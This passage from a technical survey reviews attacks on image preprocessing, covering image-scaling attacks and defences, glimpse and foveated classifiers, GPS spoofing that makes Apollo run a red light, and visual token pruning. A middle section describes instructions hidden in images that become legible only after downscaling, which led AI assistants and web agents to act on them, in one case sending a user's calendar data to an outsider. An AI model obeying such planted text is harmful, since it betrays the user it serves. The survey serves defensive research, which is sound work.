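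Pillow's bilinear and bicubic kernels weight pixels unequally, but they widen with the scaling ratio and overlap heavily, so changing one source pixel affects several output pixels. Quiring and colleagues tried to hide the attack from viewers by allowing large changes in only two pixels and changes of at most 10 grey levels in the others. They tested this on 120 image pairs with ratios between 4 and 5. The attack failed on every pair with bilinear scaling and succeeded on only one with bicubic scaling, where the changes were easy to see.

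These resizers are slower than nearest-neighbour scaling, and averaging blurs detail that a classifier may need. They also dilute the attacker's pixels without removing them. The leftover noise was too weak to make VGG19 recognise the target, but the network sometimes failed to recognise the source. A filter meant to catch forbidden pictures fails if it doesn't recognise the source, whatever label the network gives instead.

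### Repairing the pixels before resizing

Quiring and colleagues propose repairing the image before resizing it in systems that have to keep a vulnerable resizer. The defender knows which pixels the resizer will read, and replaces each of them with a value from its neighbours. One version uses the median of a window 2β pixels on each side, leaving out the other pixels that the resizer will read. A faster version copies a randomly chosen pixel from the window.

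Both filters stopped all the existing attacks from reaching their target classes. With the median filter, VGG19 gave at least 99.6% of the attacked images the source's original label, and the filter hardly affected untouched images. The random filter recovered 88% to 98% of the original labels, depending on the library and algorithm, and preserved 89% to 98% of the labels on untouched images. Both filters ran much faster than VGG19.

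An attacker has to change about half of the pixels in each window to defeat the median filter. In tests with an attacker who knew about the filter, it worked until the attacker could change 40% of each window, and changing 20% already left obvious traces. The median filter therefore looks like the better choice, since it is about as secure as the random filter and loses less accuracy, but this holds only if the attacker wants to replace the whole picture.

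### Detecting the attack

Repairing an image does not show whether anyone tampered with it, so an operator who wants to find the attacker or check a collection of training images also needs detection. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* compares two families of detection methods.

Frequency methods break the image down into waves of different frequencies. An image-scaling attack changes pixels at regular intervals, which produces peaks in the frequency spectrum at positions the defender can calculate from the image size and output size. *Decamouflage* proposed counting peaks, but ordinary pictures can also have them, for example from a car's radiator grille, and in this comparison its method did no better than guessing. Checking for peaks only at the predicted positions identified every attack that replaced the whole picture, with no false alarms.

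Spatial methods compare the pixels directly. One shrinks the image and enlarges it again, which makes a hidden target fill the frame. Another repairs the image with the median filter and measures how much it changed. Both were right at least 98% of the time with a suitable measure of difference.

Small changes are harder to find. The researchers also used scaling attacks to insert a black square of 225 pixels into the 224 × 224 result, as someone might do to plant a hidden trigger in training data. The best frequency method reached an accuracy of 90% and the best spatial method 76%. Since half of the test images were untouched and false alarms were rare, these figures mean that the methods caught about 81% and 54% of the attacks. (The paper describes the spatial result as catching at least three out of four attacks, which confuses accuracy with the share of attacks caught.)

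Frequency methods do badly against an attacker who knows about them. The researchers added decoy peaks, which reduced the best method's accuracy from nearly 100% to 62%, while 99% of the altered images still produced the target's label. The images lost some brightness and contrast. The researchers expect spatial methods to withstand such attackers, because a hidden target that appears when the image is shrunk will still be there when it is enlarged again. This is a good argument when the attack replaces the whole picture, but they did not test it with a new attack.

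### Attacking the resizer and the network together

All these defences are designed for attackers who want the classifier to receive a completely different picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) describes an attacker who instead sends an adversarial example through the resizer. The classifier receives almost the original picture, with small changes that exploit a weakness in the network. These changes are much smaller than those needed to turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so they are much easier to hide.

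Gao and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the final label and must query the classifier repeatedly to find a change that works. Such attacks try random changes, see which ones affect the label, and move in the most promising direction. The resizer removes most random changes to a large image, so Gao and colleagues chose changes at the network's input size and then converted them into changes to the large image that survive shrinking.

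The experiment used OpenCV's bilinear scaling to reduce ImageNet photographs from 672 × 672 pixels to 224 × 224, the input size of the ResNet-50 classifier. The table gives the success rates of two existing attack methods after 20,000 queries, under the same limit on the size of the change (adjusted for resolution).

| What the attacker faces | HopSkipJump | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | 53% | 52% |
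| An unprotected resizer and the network | 90% | 86% |
| Median filter, resizer and network | 67% | 59% |

An unprotected resizer therefore made the network considerably easier to attack, and larger images made it easier still. In a second test, with photographs of faces, the attack succeeded 60% of the time after 10,000 queries at a ratio of 3 and 90% at a ratio of 5, compared with 11% against the network alone. On a commercial image-analysis service from Tencent, including the resizer in the attack raised the success rate from 22% to 52%.

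Gao and colleagues tested five defences and concluded that four of them fail: the median filter and the three detectors from *Decamouflage*. The median filter fails because an attacker who wants to move the median by a few grey levels needs to change only the pixels whose values lie between the old median and the new one, and only slightly. The filter is stronger against larger changes, since replacing a dark pixel with a bright one requires changing about half of the window. The detectors fail because the hidden change is so small that the differences they measure look like those of ordinary pictures.

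With HopSkipJump, the attacker gained 37 percentage points from the unprotected resizer but only 14 from the resizer with the median filter. The filter therefore removed more than half of the advantage, and it removed even more with Sign-OPT, so "ineffective" is too strong a word for it. But HopSkipJump succeeded only 34% of the time without the adaptation that Gao and colleagues made for the filter. An evaluation with an attacker who ignored the filter would therefore have given the false impression that the filtered system was safer than the network alone.

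Of the five defences, only the random filter withstood attack. Averaged over its random choices, it gives every pixel in the window the same weight, which makes any resizer that follows it behave like area scaling. Gao and colleagues could not gain an advantage from the resizer even with full knowledge of the network. This reverses the earlier ranking of the filters, because the random filter also reduces accuracy more on untouched images.

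Gao and colleagues advise operators to use a resizer that is safe by design instead of adding a filter. They acknowledge that switching can require different software libraries, reduce accuracy or even require retraining the network. There is little reason not to use such a resizer in a new system. Even with a perfect resizer, though, the attacker would still achieve the success rates in the first row of the table, since those come from the network itself.

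The 2023 detection study excluded this combined attack because the attack depends on the particular network. The study's favourable results for spatial detection therefore apply only to attackers who replace all or part of the picture with visibly different content.

### Instructions that appear only after shrinking

Vision-language models made the problem more serious because they can follow written instructions in a picture. If an instruction becomes legible only after downscaling, the user who uploads the picture does not see it. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* on several products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the assistant Genspark. In the most serious case, an assistant that had permission to use connected services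 without asking the user first sent the user's calendar data to an outsider.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads and not shrinking images at all, rather than relying on the least vulnerable scaling algorithm. If a system has to shrink images, it should show users the version that the model receives. The most important recommendation is that text in a picture should never be able to trigger a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. This also protects against hidden instructions that arrive by other routes.

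Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, used a model's answers to improve such pictures step by step. Their evidence is thin, as they tested only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 images. Their summary gives a success rate of 84.5%, but their detailed results give 87% and 91% for the two versions of the method. The summary also compares its 84.5% with 32.1% for attacks without feedback, a comparison missing from the detailed results. They suggest checking whether a picture means the same thing at several sizes, but did not test this.

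A larger study did test this. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made 300 pictures and showed them to four closed models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. They counted an attack as successful when a model did not report the hidden instruction at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it after the picture was shrunk to 64 × 64. The average success rate was 58.75%.

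The rate fell at larger sizes, to 17.7% at 128 × 128, 6.9% at 224 × 224 and 5.6% at 336 × 336. Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size a stress test and do not assume that deployed models shrink pictures that far. A success also shows only that the model failed to report the text at full size, and a person might still have noticed it.

An agent can read an instruction without obeying it. Zhao and colleagues put the same pictures on web pages and had two AI agents, programs that operate a browser for a user, work with them. Compared with a baseline, the rate at which the agents noticed the instruction rose from 37% to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 13% to 30% for GPT-4o. Harmful actions remained rare, rising from 2.3% to 4.0% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.7% to 3.7% for GPT-4o. If each rate covers all 300 cases, that is five or six more cases per agent, which is only weak evidence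 that the pictures changed what the agents did.

In a separate test with 100 pictures and an open model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% of the time with area scaling or median filtering. Blurring, compression and random masking did not help either. Area scaling stops the attack that Quiring and colleagues studied because it averages away fine detail on the sampling grid. The message in these pictures has to survive averaging for the attack to work, so a resizer that averages accurately preserves it.

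Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, has a model read each picture once at 512 pixels and nine times at smaller sizes, using three scaling algorithms. It rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. This reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 test pictures. After the researchers adapted the attack to ScaleGuard, it succeeded on 42.5% of 40 new pictures without the defence and 15.0% with it.

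ScaleGuard rejected none of the 110 harmless pictures in the two tests. With so few pictures, the true rate of false alarms could still be 2% or 3%, which would be high for a service that receives millions of uploads. The method also needs ten readings per picture, which takes a lot of computation, and it failed to stop about a third of the attacks that worked without it.

### When two different images become the same input

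The attacks described so far change the model's input. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) studied changes that a person can see but that leave this input bit-for-bit identical. The invariance argument for fixed crops already covers pixels with no weight, but they showed that such changes are possible even when the resizer uses every pixel.

Area scaling at ratio 2, the simplest case, replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels in a row with their average, so making one pixel brighter and the other darker by the same amount doesn't change the output. A person would see a figure drawn in fine light and dark stripes on a grey background, but scaling would turn it into plain grey. At ratio 8, each output pixel is the average of a block of 64 source pixels, which leaves 63 independent ways to change the block without changing the output.

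In general, a resizer multiplies an image's pixels x by a matrix K. If K maps a nonzero change d to zero, then K(x + d) = Kx, so the classifier receives the same input for x and x + d. Such changes always exist for a downscaler because it produces fewer numbers than it receives. But there may be none that fit into a real image, whose pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255.

Cakiroglu and colleagues first calculated suitable changes as fractions and rounded them to whole numbers, but all 72 attempts failed, with about 1% of the output values still different. But resizers in the systems they studied use whole-number weights internally, so they could look for whole-number solutions directly. For bicubic scaling at ratio 2, the smallest solution is the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) across four neighbouring columns. At ratio 1.5, every solution of this type away from the image's edges contains a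 number above five billion, so none can be used in an image.

They checked 20 combinations of input and output size, taken from the preprocessing of published models, with bicubic scaling. Their method could produce identical inputs in the 17 cases with whole-number ratios, and they proved that it could not in the three with fractional ratios. Fractional ratios are not always safe, because the method worked with bilinear scaling at a ratio of 3.01. None of the four kernel types they examined blocked the method at every ratio.

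Cakiroglu and colleagues then made pairs of images with different correct answers, such as two visible bands in one and three in the other. For three open vision-language systems, all 45 pairs produced identical inputs, while none of 147 control attempts did. In the 18 pairs for which they compared the model's internal scores, the scores for both images were exactly the same. A model that must choose between the two answers can only be correct half the time on average on such a pair, and asking it to look again or think longer cannot improve that.

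This guarantee holds only if the two inputs are identical. If they differ in even one value, some classifier could in principle tell them apart, though an actual model may not. The model must also have no other access to the image, such as a second copy at higher resolution. One of the three systems received each picture both as nine tiles and as a small overview, so the researchers had to find a change that disappeared in both.

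The method is still quite limited as a way of hiding evidence. The stripes must be strong enough for people to see, and the picture needs enough room between black and white to hold them. Of 200 ordinary test images that the researchers resized to suit the method, 48 yielded identical inputs, and the added marks were clearly legible in only eight of those. Pictures rarely have a suitable size by chance, but an attacker can choose the size.

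Area scaling remains a good defence against image-scaling attacks because it prevents an attacker from secretly choosing what the classifier receives. Like every downscaler, it loses some of the detail that people see. There are more possible large images than small ones, so some different images must become the same input, even where Cakiroglu and colleagues proved their construction impossible. An attacker cannot use the construction when a system passes images on at their original resolution.

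## Classifiers that choose where to look

Some classifiers compute the inspected region from the image instead of using a fixed crop or sampling grid. The idea comes from human vision. Only the fovea, a small area in the middle of the retina, records fine detail, and the eye keeps moving to point it at different things. People are also mostly unaffected by the faint perturbations (changes added to an image's pixels) that cause neural networks to misclassify images, and several research groups have asked whether this is partly because people choose where to look.

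### Saliency crops, glimpses and foveation

A system that uses saliency crops picks all its regions before the classifier starts. It estimates how much each part of the image stands out, cuts a few rectangles around the parts that stand out most, and enlarges them to the classifier's input size. The classifier then scores each crop and averages the scores.

A glimpse model picks its regions one at a time. It takes a small crop, updates an internal summary of the crops so far, and uses that summary to compute the position of the next one. After a set number of glimpses, it outputs a label. Designers usually train the choice of position by trial and error, rewarding positions that lead to the correct label. One known problem is that a strong image network can do well with almost any glimpse, so the model stops learning where to look. *EVA* (2026), a glimpse model, addresses this partly by adjusting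 the randomness of its choices to the size of its prediction errors.

A foveated model keeps a wider view but makes it sharp only around a fixation point. Some models blur the image increasingly with distance from that point. Others use log-polar sampling, which takes samples on rings around the fixation point, with the rings spaced further apart towards the edge. *FoAViS* (2026) combines log-polar sampling with learned fixation points, which were more informative than points chosen by simple rules.

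### How Saccader classifies an image

*Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) describes a hard-attention model that processes 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photographs in four steps.

1. One network computes features for overlapping squares of 77 × 77 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart. This gives 19 × 19 = 361 locations. For each location, the network also computes a score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, using only the pixels in that square.
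2. A second network combines features from neighbouring locations, so it can judge a square by its surroundings.
3. A selection unit gives every location a score and takes the highest. It then subtracts 100,000 from that location's score so that the same square cannot win again, recalculates the other scores and takes the next one. In training it does this six times.
4. The model averages the category scores of the selected squares and outputs the category with the highest average.

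If zₖ(l) is the score for category k at location l, and l₁ to l₆ are the selected locations, the label is the k that maximises

(1/6) · [zₖ(l₁) + … + zₖ(l₆)].

Each square covers about 12% of the picture, but the selected squares overlap heavily. The most accurate version passes matching crops from a larger copy of the picture to a stronger network. It reached 75.0% accuracy with six crops that together covered 29% of the picture.

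Coverage is much higher than 29% because pixels outside the crops also influence the selection. The selection involves no randomness at test time, so anyone with the weights can predict it.

### Re-cropping weakens a finished perturbation

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) argue in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* that foveation helps protect classifiers against adversarial examples. They use "foveation" for any step that crops a region and resizes it to the classifier's input size, without blurring.

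Their argument starts from the observation that a network's response is roughly linear for small changes to an object it recognises. If f(x) is the score for the correct category and ε is the perturbation, then

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + w · ε,

where w describes how strongly the score responds to each pixel. The attacker chooses ε to match w, so that many tiny changes add up to a large fall in the score. Cropping and resizing, written T, is also linear, so after re-cropping the score is roughly f(T(x)) + w · T(ε). The first term barely changes, since the network learned to recognise objects at many positions and sizes. The second term shrinks because the shifted and stretched perturbation no longer matches w.

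Luo and colleagues tested this with three networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they computed the smallest perturbation they could find that pushed the correct label out of the network's top five. Then they cropped the altered image and classified it again. The table gives the share of images with the correct label in the top five.

| Network | Unaltered image | Altered image | Altered, cropped to the object | Altered, three saliency crops |
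|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 1.0% | 83.1% | 78.8% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 0.6% | 82.6% | 81.6% |

The object crop relies on a hand-drawn box around the object, which a deployed system would not have. The saliency crops did nearly as well without one. When Luo and colleagues perturbed pictures that they had already cropped to the object and then shifted the crop slightly, accuracy rose from 2–3% to between 77% and 83%, so removing background clutter does not explain the recovery.

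These figures overstate how well re-cropping works, because the smallest perturbation that fools a network only just fools it, and almost any weakening restores the correct label. A second test used perturbations of a fixed size, averaging 5.3 grey levels per pixel, well below the roughly 15 at which Luo and colleagues began to notice them. With saliency crops, accuracy on the altered images rose from 16% to 59% for GoogLeNet and from 15% to 52% for VGG.

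They also tried ten standard crops: the four corners and the centre, each with its mirror image. Averaging all ten gave 56% accuracy for GoogLeNet and 40% for VGG. Three crops picked at random from the ten gave 49% and 34%. Re-cropping therefore recovered much of the lost accuracy in this test, but both networks stayed far below the 85–87% they reached on unaltered pictures.

The attacker in these experiments knew the network but not the crop that would follow, and did not try to influence the choice of crop. Luo and colleagues noticed that the saliency maps hardly changed under attack, which they attributed to the perturbations being designed to fool the classifier and not the saliency program.

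### Attackers who know about the crops

Elsayed and colleagues object that this experiment measures transfer, meaning how well a perturbation made for one crop works on another. It does not show what happens when an attacker designs one perturbation to work on many crops.

The linear approximation that Luo and colleagues use makes the objection concrete. Suppose a system averages its scores over K crops, and gᵢ describes how the score for crop i responds to each pixel of the full image. The perturbation changes the average score by

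(1/K) · (g₁ + … + g_K) · ε = ḡ · ε.

This is again linear in ε, so the attacker can minimise it just as easily. If no pixel may change by more than e, the largest possible fall is e times the sum of the absolute values in ḡ. When the gᵢ are similar in size but otherwise unrelated, this is about 1/√K of the fall that the attacker could cause with a single crop, or 58% for three crops. Using several crops weakens the attack, but a somewhat larger perturbation makes up for it. Elsayed and colleagues also cite work from 2018 in which perturbations optimised over random views stayed effective under rescaling, rotation and shifting. A later section covers these attacks.

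Luo and colleagues accept that an attacker can defeat any particular crop, but argue that the defender can then switch to another. Switching helps only if the defender chooses last and the attacker cannot predict the choice. Saccader's choice is determined by its weights and the image, so an attacker with full knowledge of the model can predict it.

To test this, Elsayed and colleagues attacked 3,906 random ImageNet validation images, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 of its range, which is too little for people to see. One attack, PGD, follows the gradient (how the output responds to each pixel) in small steps, up to 300 in this test. The other, a gradient-free attack called SPSA, estimates how to change the pixels to cause an error by submitting slightly different versions of an image and comparing the outputs. It used up to 819,200 versions of each image.

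| Model | Unaltered images | Gradient-free attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | 70.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| DRAM, an older glimpse model | 66.6% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| BagNet-77-lowD, Saccader's first network on its own | 72.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-v2-50, an ordinary network | 76.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Saccader was hardly more robust than the ordinary network. Picking the highest-scoring location is a discrete choice with no gradient, so the gradient attack used only the classification network's gradient and did not account for which squares Saccader might select after the image changed. It still succeeded on nearly every image. The gradient-free attack measured the whole system's response, including any change in the selected squares, but changing the selection was not a separate objective.

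The DRAM result is a little less general because Elsayed and colleagues tested a modified version. In the original design, the classifying part also receives blurred views of a larger area. They restricted it to the sharp 77 × 77 crop to make it comparable with Saccader, so the original might behave differently. They also leave open whether random selection would help. For comparison, they cite a network from another study that kept 39.2% accuracy with adversarial training alone, under a limit eight times as large.

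This result makes sense given how selection works. The classifier does not use most of the picture, so perturbations there cannot change the category scores directly. But the attacker can concentrate on the selected squares, and the classifier uses no other evidence that could offset those changes.

### Log-polar glimpses with random fixations

In *Recurrent Attention Model with Log-Polar Mapping is Robust Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kiritani and Ono (2020) accepted that glimpses with square crops had failed and tried log-polar ones instead. Their model has a "what" pathway, which identifies the object, and a "where" pathway, which proposes the next fixation point. The first point is random, and the model draws each later one from a normal distribution around the proposed position. Using ten glimpses per run and averaging over 20 runs, it classified 64.8% of ImageNet validation images correctly.

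They attacked the model with the same two methods and the same limit of 2/255, using ten glimpses and a single run. The percentages are attack success rates.

| Image size | Gradient-free attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 55 of 156 (35%) | 436 of 498 (88%) |
| Original size | 17 of 176 (10%) | 269 of 559 (48%) |

At 224 × 224, the size used for Saccader, the gradient attack succeeded on most images. The gradient-free attack's much lower success rate therefore reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the model. Random fixations make this attack's comparisons noisy, since two nearly identical images can get different scores merely because the model looked at different places.

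The result at original size is more interesting, but the attack may have been too weak there too. Because the fixations are random, each gradient is computed for one path through the picture, and the model may take another path next time. Kiritani and Ono do not describe averaging over many paths, so their attack has some of the same weakness as the perturbations that Luo and colleagues made for a single crop. They also found that smaller steps raised the success rate, which suggests that their initial settings understated the model's vulnerability. The gradient attack used only the "what" pathway, so it was not designed to change the fixations.

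### Training on foveated images

Foveation can also help by changing what the classifier learns in training. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) introduces R-Blur, which preprocesses images for an ordinary network. R-Blur adds random noise to an image, then blurs it and reduces its colour saturation, with both effects increasing with distance from a fixation point. During training, the fixation points are random. When classifying a new image, a network that predicts human gaze picks five points, and the classifier averages its scores for the five resulting versions.

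Shah and Raj tested R-Blur against a white-box attacker using APGD, a strong gradient method, for 25 steps. On ImageNet, accuracy averaged over attacks of several strengths was 17.2% with R-Blur and 0.1% for the unmodified network. R-Blur also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 70.3% to 60.5%. Adversarial training did better on both measures, with 43.5% under attack and 61.3% on unaltered images. R-Blur did better on ordinary damage such as noise, fog and compression, with 39.0% against 34.2% for adversarial training.

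The gain under attack appears to be real. Shah and Raj held the random noise fixed, increased the number of attack steps and tried other ways of computing the gradient, and the result barely changed. But most of the gain comes from components other than choosing where to look. When they removed one component at a time, noise during training mattered most, followed by the blurring that grows with distance. Using five fixation points instead of one in the centre came third.

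They also computed certified accuracy for 200 images from each of two datasets, using a method whose guarantee holds with high probability. R-Blur's certified accuracy was close to that of a network trained on noise alone, and higher when certification used more noise than training. They placed the fixation points at the centre, or at the centre and the four corners, so the guarantee does not cover a system that picks its own points.

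The attacks also did not test how R-Blur chooses its fixation points. Shah and Raj computed the fixations on the unaltered images and kept them the same during and after the attack, whereas in use R-Blur would compute them from the altered image. Keeping them the same helped the attacker by removing a source of uncertainty, but it also meant the attacker could not gain anything by moving them.

The choice of fixation point may matter a great deal. In a separate experiment, Shah and Raj tried 49 fixation points per image and counted an image as correct if any point gave the right label. Measured this way, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 10 percentage points. Part of that rise comes from having 49 attempts, but for some images only a few of the points gave the right label. An attacker who could steer the model away from those points might not need to alter the object.

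### Active vision systems and borrowed perturbations

*On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) studies a weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the target model. The attacker computes perturbations for an ordinary network and hopes they also work on the target.

One target was GFNet, which classifies a shrunken copy of the picture, then takes up to three small crops from the full-size version, choosing each position based on the inputs it has already processed. The other, FALcon, starts from a grid of points, widens a window around each promising one until it contains the object, and classifies the most confident window. Mukherjee and colleagues tested both on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They conclude that both systems are two to three times as robust as an ordinary network.

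Their own control experiment suggests that much of GFNet's advantage comes simply from shrinking the images. They took images perturbed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 and shrank them before giving them back to the same network. The table compares its accuracy with that of GFNet versions using inputs of the same size, under a standard gradient attack.

| Input size | Images | ResNet-50 | GFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
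| 96 × 96 | Unaltered | 52.4% | 75.9% |
| 96 × 96 | Perturbed | 46.0% | 51.9% |
| 128 × 128 | Unaltered | 64.4% | 76.7% |
| 128 × 128 | Perturbed | 51.4% | 46.0% |

Without shrinking, the attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0%. Shrinking the images alone restored it to 46% or 51%, depending on the size. At the larger size, ResNet-50 did better than GFNet, although it had never been trained on small images. GFNet is much more accurate on unaltered images, but it lost more accuracy to the attack. Resizing destroys a perturbation that the attacker did not design to survive it, whether or not the system then chooses where to look.

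The attacker can also allow for the shrinking by computing the perturbations on images already reduced to 96 × 96. When Mukherjee and colleagues did this, GFNet's accuracy fell to 18.0%, even though they still used ResNet-50, not GFNet, to compute the perturbations.

The attacks in these experiments changed where FALcon fixated, even though they did not target that choice. FALcon kept fewer of its starting points, and in one example it found a false one away from the object. Many of the remaining points still led to the right answer, which Mukherjee and colleagues take as evidence that several fixations help. They call for white-box attacks designed for such systems.

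### A transformer that selects image pieces

Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) did run white-box attacks on FDT, their model in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*. FDT divides an image into small pieces and selects which ones to process at each layer. Skipped pieces pass to the next layer unchanged, so a later layer can still select them. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, a version with a target of processing half of the pieces had 81.9% clean accuracy, against 80.9% for DeiT, the ordinary model it builds on, and used about a third less computation.

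Average accuracy over 12 attacks and one test with random noise rose from 26.3% to 33.3%. Akkaya and colleagues describe this gain of 7 percentage points as a 27% improvement, measured relative to the original accuracy. Under APGD, the method Shah and Raj used, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 15.2%. Under the strongest gradient attack, which allowed larger changes, it rose only from 0.8% to 2.5%.

A further result is doubtful: a version that aims to process a fifth of the pieces kept far more accuracy under APGD, at 46.7%, but a one-step attack with the same limit on pixel changes reduced it to 32.0%. Ten steps of APGD should do at least as much damage as one step of a simpler method, and against DeiT they did much more, leaving 8.9% accuracy compared with 21.9%. The selection step probably caused the longer attack to get stuck.

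The attacks used FDT's actual yes-or-no selection of image pieces, which changes abruptly and has no useful gradient. Altering an image could therefore change which pieces FDT selected, but the attacker could not use a gradient to guide that change. For training, Akkaya and colleagues had replaced this selection with a smooth approximation that does have a gradient. An adaptive attacker could use the same approximation, but Akkaya and colleagues did not test such an attack.

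### Moving the camera

A system that controls a camera can move to a new viewpoint and gather evidence that re-cropping the same pixels cannot provide. In *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model, REIN-EAD, to move a simulated camera around an object or a face and combine the views. They tested it against adversarial patches that stay fixed to the object or face as the camera moves.

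In object classification, three attacks not tailored to the defence succeeded 3% to 4% of the time, compared with 94% to 100% against an undefended classifier. An adaptive attack raised the rate to 29%, while adaptive attacks on the seven other defences succeeded between 45% and 100% of the time. The attack that reached 29% assumed random camera movements instead of the learned ones, so it allowed for many viewpoints but did not try to control which one came next.

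For face recognition, Yang and colleagues also attacked the choice of viewpoint directly, with patches designed to keep the camera still. They report that the system withstood this and their other adaptive attacks. In a comparison of the system's components, the adaptive attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against the complete system, while an attack that ignored the defence succeeded 7.4% of the time. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the second attack, so 4.2% is not the worst case.

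The learned movements contributed to the protection. In an earlier version of the system, adding them reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 31% to 16%. The most thorough attack, which followed the gradient through every view and movement, worked only on a four-step version, because attacking all 16 steps of the full system needed more memory than the researchers' graphics card had.

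## Attacks that change which region is examined

The experiments on glimpse models mostly tested attackers who altered the evidence but did not try to control which region the model inspected next. An attacker can also target the step that selects the region. If the attacker moves the inspected region from a red traffic light to a green one further away, the classifier correctly reports the colour of the distant light, and the car runs the red light.

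Let z be whatever determines the region, such as a map, a position or a set of scores. The system's output is then f(S(x, z)). An attacker who can change z can change the output even if f classifies every region correctly.

### Finding a traffic light with a map

A self-driving car's camera may capture several traffic lights at once, but the car must obey the one at the intersection it is approaching. Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, finds that light in five steps, using a detailed map that records where each traffic light stands.

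1. The software estimates the car's position and looks up the next traffic light on the map.
2. From the two positions, it calculates where the light should appear in the camera image.
3. It cuts out a rectangle around that point, with a margin for small errors in the map and the estimated position.
4. One network finds all the traffic lights in the rectangle, and another identifies their colours.
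5. The software picks the light closest to the expected point and uses its colour to plan the car's movements.

The result therefore depends on the estimated position, which can come partly or wholly from GPS. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so a transmitter near the car can imitate them and give the receiver a false position.

*Fooling Perception via Location* (Tang, Shen and Chen, 2021) tested the effect of false positions on Apollo 5.0 in a driving simulator. In one scenario, the nearest light was red and the light at the next intersection was green. A position error of a few metres moved the rectangle off the red light but kept the green one inside it, and the car drove through the red light. In the other scenario, the nearest light was green, and the false position left no light in the rectangle. The car stopped because the map showed a light that the software could not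 find.

With accurate positions, the car always obeyed the correct light. With false ones, the attack's success rate depended on the settings and reached 100% in both scenarios. Each setting was tested only five times, so a 100% result is still compatible with a true rate of about 55%. Making the car run the red light took more precision than making it stop. If the position error was too small, the red light stayed in the rectangle, and if it was too large, both lights disappeared and the car stopped.

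The experiment used a car that relies on GPS alone. By default, Apollo combines GPS with LiDAR, a laser scanner, so an attacker who fakes GPS signals cannot set the combined position freely. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work that shifted a combined position by as much as 10 metres, but they did not combine that attack with their own. They also acknowledge a simpler attack on a car with GPS alone, which is to make it calculate that it is on a road without traffic lights, so that it never searches for one. The attack on the search area therefore matters most for cars with combined positioning, which the experiment did not cover. The experiment also tested only one driving system on one simulated road, and the false positions came from software instead of a radio transmitter.

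Tang and colleagues tested no defence, but the five steps suggest some. The software could check the GPS position against the car's other sensors and treat it as unreliable when they disagree. It could also search a wider rectangle, which would keep the right light in view despite larger errors. However, the last step would still pick the light closest to the wrong point, so the software would also need a rule for conflicts, such as stopping when it finds both a red and a green light. This rule would cause some needless stops. Finally, the software could occasionally search the whole image and compare all the lights it finds with the map. If the camera shows the expected arrangement of lights shifted to one side, the estimated position is probably wrong.

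### How visual token pruning selects pieces of an image

With visual token pruning, the scores that determine the region come from the image itself, so the attacker does not need to interfere with any outside data. A vision-language model cuts an image into small squares, and its vision encoder turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that the language model can process together with words. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that most of these studies use, produces 576 tokens per image, and pruning discards most of them.

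A typical method gives each image token j a score based on attention, the weight that the model puts on one token while it processes another. If R is a set of words from the user's question and a(i, j) is the attention from word i to image token j, the score is

s(j) = (1/|R|) · Σ a(i, j), summed over all i in R.

The model keeps the k tokens with the highest scores and drops the rest. If it keeps 20% of 576 tokens, k is 116. FastV and SparseVLM, two widely used methods, compute the scores from the question, so changing the question can change which parts of an image are dropped. VisionZip, VisPruner and PruMerge rank tokens by attention inside the vision encoder, without using the question. Some methods merge the less important tokens into a few summary tokens instead of deleting them.

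The selection depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot change if every score changes by less than half the gap between the last token kept and the first one dropped. This gap is usually tiny. The attention from one word adds up to 1 over all tokens, so the average score of 576 image tokens is at most 1/576, or about 0.0017, and the scores of neighbours in the ranking tend to differ by much less than that. Swapping two tokens near the cut-off usually does little harm because neither is very important, so an attacker has to push a decisive token down past all the tokens between it and the cut-off.

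Even random noise can change which parts of an image a model examines. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, found that adding noise to test images reduced accuracy more when the model pruned its tokens, especially when it kept few of them. When they made the model keep the tokens it would have kept for the clean image, accuracy returned almost to its normal level, although the tokens still came from the noisy image. Most of the additional damage therefore came from the changed selection.

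In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected attacked images that LLaVA got right with all its tokens but wrong after pruning. They then replaced 7.5% of the individually kept tokens with others. Random replacements corrected 17% of the errors, while replacements chosen with knowledge of the right answer corrected 42%. The second method is not a defence, because a deployed system does not know the right answer, but the result confirms that the model's accuracy depends on which tokens it keeps as well as how many.

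### Corrupting the surviving tokens

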